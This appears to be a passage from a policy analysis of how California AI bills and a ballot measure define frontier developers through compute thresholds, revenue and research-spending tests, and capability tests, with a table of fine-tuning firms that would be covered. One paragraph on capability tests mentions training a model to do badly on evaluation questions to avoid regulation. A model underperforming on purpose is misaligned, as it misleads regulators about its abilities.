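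Some supporters of regulation think even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too high. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analyzing SB 27* that algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model trained with less compute than that could probably outperform older, larger models. They back the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they want its exemption for such models removed or revised.

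### Which fine-tuning firms a lower threshold would reach

Lowering the threshold tenfold would cover few additional firms for their own fine-tuning. Performing 10^25 operations costs about $14 million in chip time at $2 an hour, or $21 million at $2.95. The large enterprises in a16z's latest survey spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models for all purposes. But in ICONIQ's survey, companies with AI products that were already growing spent an average of $18 million a year on training, enough for about 1.3 × 10^25 operations at $2 an hour if they spent it all on one model.

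The result changes if a firm must also count the compute used to train its base model, and SB 53 is unclear on whether it must. Very few models have passed 10^26, and a firm can easily avoid fine-tuning one. But several open models are near or above 10^25. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 to pretrain, so post-training with even a tenth as much compute would put it above 10^25. If the threshold were 10^25, a firm could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning either model for an afternoon.

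The table is based on a hypothetical bill that lowers the threshold to 10^25 and keeps SB 53's wording on whose compute counts. The revenue floor is $500 million, which SB 53 applies only to its heavier duties. The columns without a floor therefore show which firms would have the basic duties, and the columns with one show which would also have the heavier duties.

| Firm | Own compute, no floor | Own compute, with floor | Base model included, no floor | Base model included, with floor |
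|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup training an adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Startup running a small job on Llama 3.1 405B | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Retailer with $1 billion in revenue running the same job | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Startup with $100 million in revenue that adds 1.5 × 10^25 to an open model | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
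| Large company that does the same | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A revenue floor therefore protects startups but does little for the retailer, which is no more an AI developer than the startup in the row above. If the law counted only a firm's own compute, neither would need protection, and the floor would mainly exempt startups that do a lot of training, which are the fine-tuning firms a legislator might most want to cover.

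Among the companies that have published details, Cursor would be covered for Composer 2.5 on either reading, because it added at least 1.6 × 10^25 itself. It would be covered for Composer 2 if the base model's compute counted, and might be covered even if it didn't. Thomson Reuters would not be covered for its model on either reading, since the total was probably no more than 4.3 × 10^24. Harvey added at most about 3.5 × 10^23 to make Tenet, so its coverage would depend on how much compute was used to train Kimi K3. If the same share of parameters is active in K3 as in K2.5, Moonshot would have passed 10^25 after about 19 trillion training tokens. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for K2, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro, so K3 may well be above the threshold.

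Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. If developers publish the weights of some of these models, ordinary fine-tuning firms will face the same doubt even if lawmakers leave the present threshold in place. A bill that lowered the threshold could remove most of the doubt by stating that a developer counts only the operations it performed or paid for.

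### Tests based on revenue or research spending

A revenue test is the easiest to check, because a firm's accounts already show its total sales. But it is one of the least relevant, because most companies' sales have nothing to do with training AI. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can train a very large model months before its revenue counts toward the test. The law also adds in the revenue of affiliates, because a company could otherwise avoid the test by moving its AI work into a separate firm with few sales.

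SB 53 has no revenue floor for its basic duties because of the SB 1047 veto. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 did not protect the public from risks created by small developers, so Wiener required all frontier developers to publish transparency reports, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. Any floor that exempts small firms altogether would face the same objection.

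Spending on AI research is closer to what legislators care about. AB 1 sets its threshold at $100 million a year. SB 27 would apply to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and had trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. The federal FRONTIER Act's threshold for large developers is also $1 billion, but over 36 months.

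These tests would exempt nearly all ordinary users of AI from the duties attached to them. The $7 million average in a16z's survey would be 7 per cent of AB 1's threshold and less than 1 per cent of SB 27's, even if all of it counted as frontier research. A retailer that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B would avoid AB 1's strongest duties however the law counted compute, but the basic duties could still apply.

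The data are much harder to produce than a revenue figure. A company would have to separate the chips used for training and experiments from those used to answer customers' questions, although it may use the same chips for both on the same day, and divide the pay of engineers who work on both research and products. Under SB 27 it would also have to assign spending to particular models, because only research on models above 10^25 counts. None of the surveys of AI spending collects figures in this form. ICONIQ's comes closest, with separate shares for training, running models and staff, but its training category covers models of every size.

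Cursor's spending on Composer 2.5 could have been above or below AB 1's $100 million threshold, even if everyone agreed on how many operations the company had used. At 40 per cent of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, the compute Cursor added would have cost between $22 million and $46 million. At 12.5 per cent of peak, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning, it would have cost roughly $70 million to $150 million, before any salaries.

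Lifland and colleagues describe several ways to game SB 27. A developer could do its research on models just below 10^25, so that the spending did not count. It could also leave research to startups, which could use the developer's newest models without the waiting period and without adding to its capped share of compute. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would still reach the developer. Firms that specialise in fine-tuning would be natural partners, since they already improve other companies' models.

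The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its computing power. A company with many types of chip could pick a method and assign its chips so that research appeared to take a smaller share. Independent verification of these figures would start in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Fines could reach the greater of $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of global revenue that the bill does not yet specify.

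Even an honest spending figure loses meaning as chips get cheaper, unless officials adjust the threshold for computing prices.

A proposed California ballot measure would combine many of these tests. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than $500 million a year in AI research spending. It also lists $500 million in annual revenue from AI-enabled products, training above 10^26 operations, and more than 500 employees in AI work. Using several measures makes it harder for a firm to avoid the law by changing one of them. But a bank or retailer could easily earn $500 million from products that use AI in some way, and a startup's valuation can change by billions after one funding round.

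The measure guards against such mistakes with a capability requirement. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), it would apply only to companies that do substantial AI research in California and whose systems exceed a capability threshold. A new state commission would set that threshold.

### Tests of what a model can do

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to define frontier models by capability. It argues that compute thresholds treat equally capable models differently, since a developer can build a highly capable model with little compute by distilling or compressing an existing one. Reasoning models add to the problem because they do much of their computation after training, when they answer prompts. The think tank wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to consult companies, write a definition based on the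 relevant dangers, and update it regularly.

The EU's AI Act already includes part of this idea, because its test for systemic risk compares a model with the most advanced ones. A relative standard keeps regulation focused on the leading models, but a model could drop out of the category because its rivals had improved, even if it was as dangerous as before and more people had learned to use it.

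A capability test would help firms that fine-tune, because they would not need to know how much compute was used to train their base model. The test could also reveal a large change made with little training. But a fine-tuned model usually keeps most of its base model's abilities. If the test finds the base model dangerously capable, it will find the same of nearly every fine-tuned version, including one that a retailer has trained to discuss its returns policy. The retailer would then have the same problem as under a law that counts the base model's compute. To avoid this, the test would have to compare the two versions, and the law would have to give the modifier duties only for abilities it had added.

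Such a test needs little information about what the firm spent on training, but it must fix how much compute the model can use to answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute to produce answers can replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. A model could therefore fail the test when given little compute and pass it when given more. A firm that wanted to avoid regulation could test the model with little compute, give it no tools, or train it to do badly on the relevant questions. A regulator could prevent some of this by running the test itself.

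To apply a capability test, California would need many more evaluators than it has. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* concludes that the state must strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. Under existing law, California's compulsory register of AI auditors starts in 2029, although Newsom has ordered agencies to move faster. Firms would also not know whether the law covered them until they had tested their finished models. Testing every fine-tuned model would be impractical, so the state would still need a simple way to choose which models to examine.
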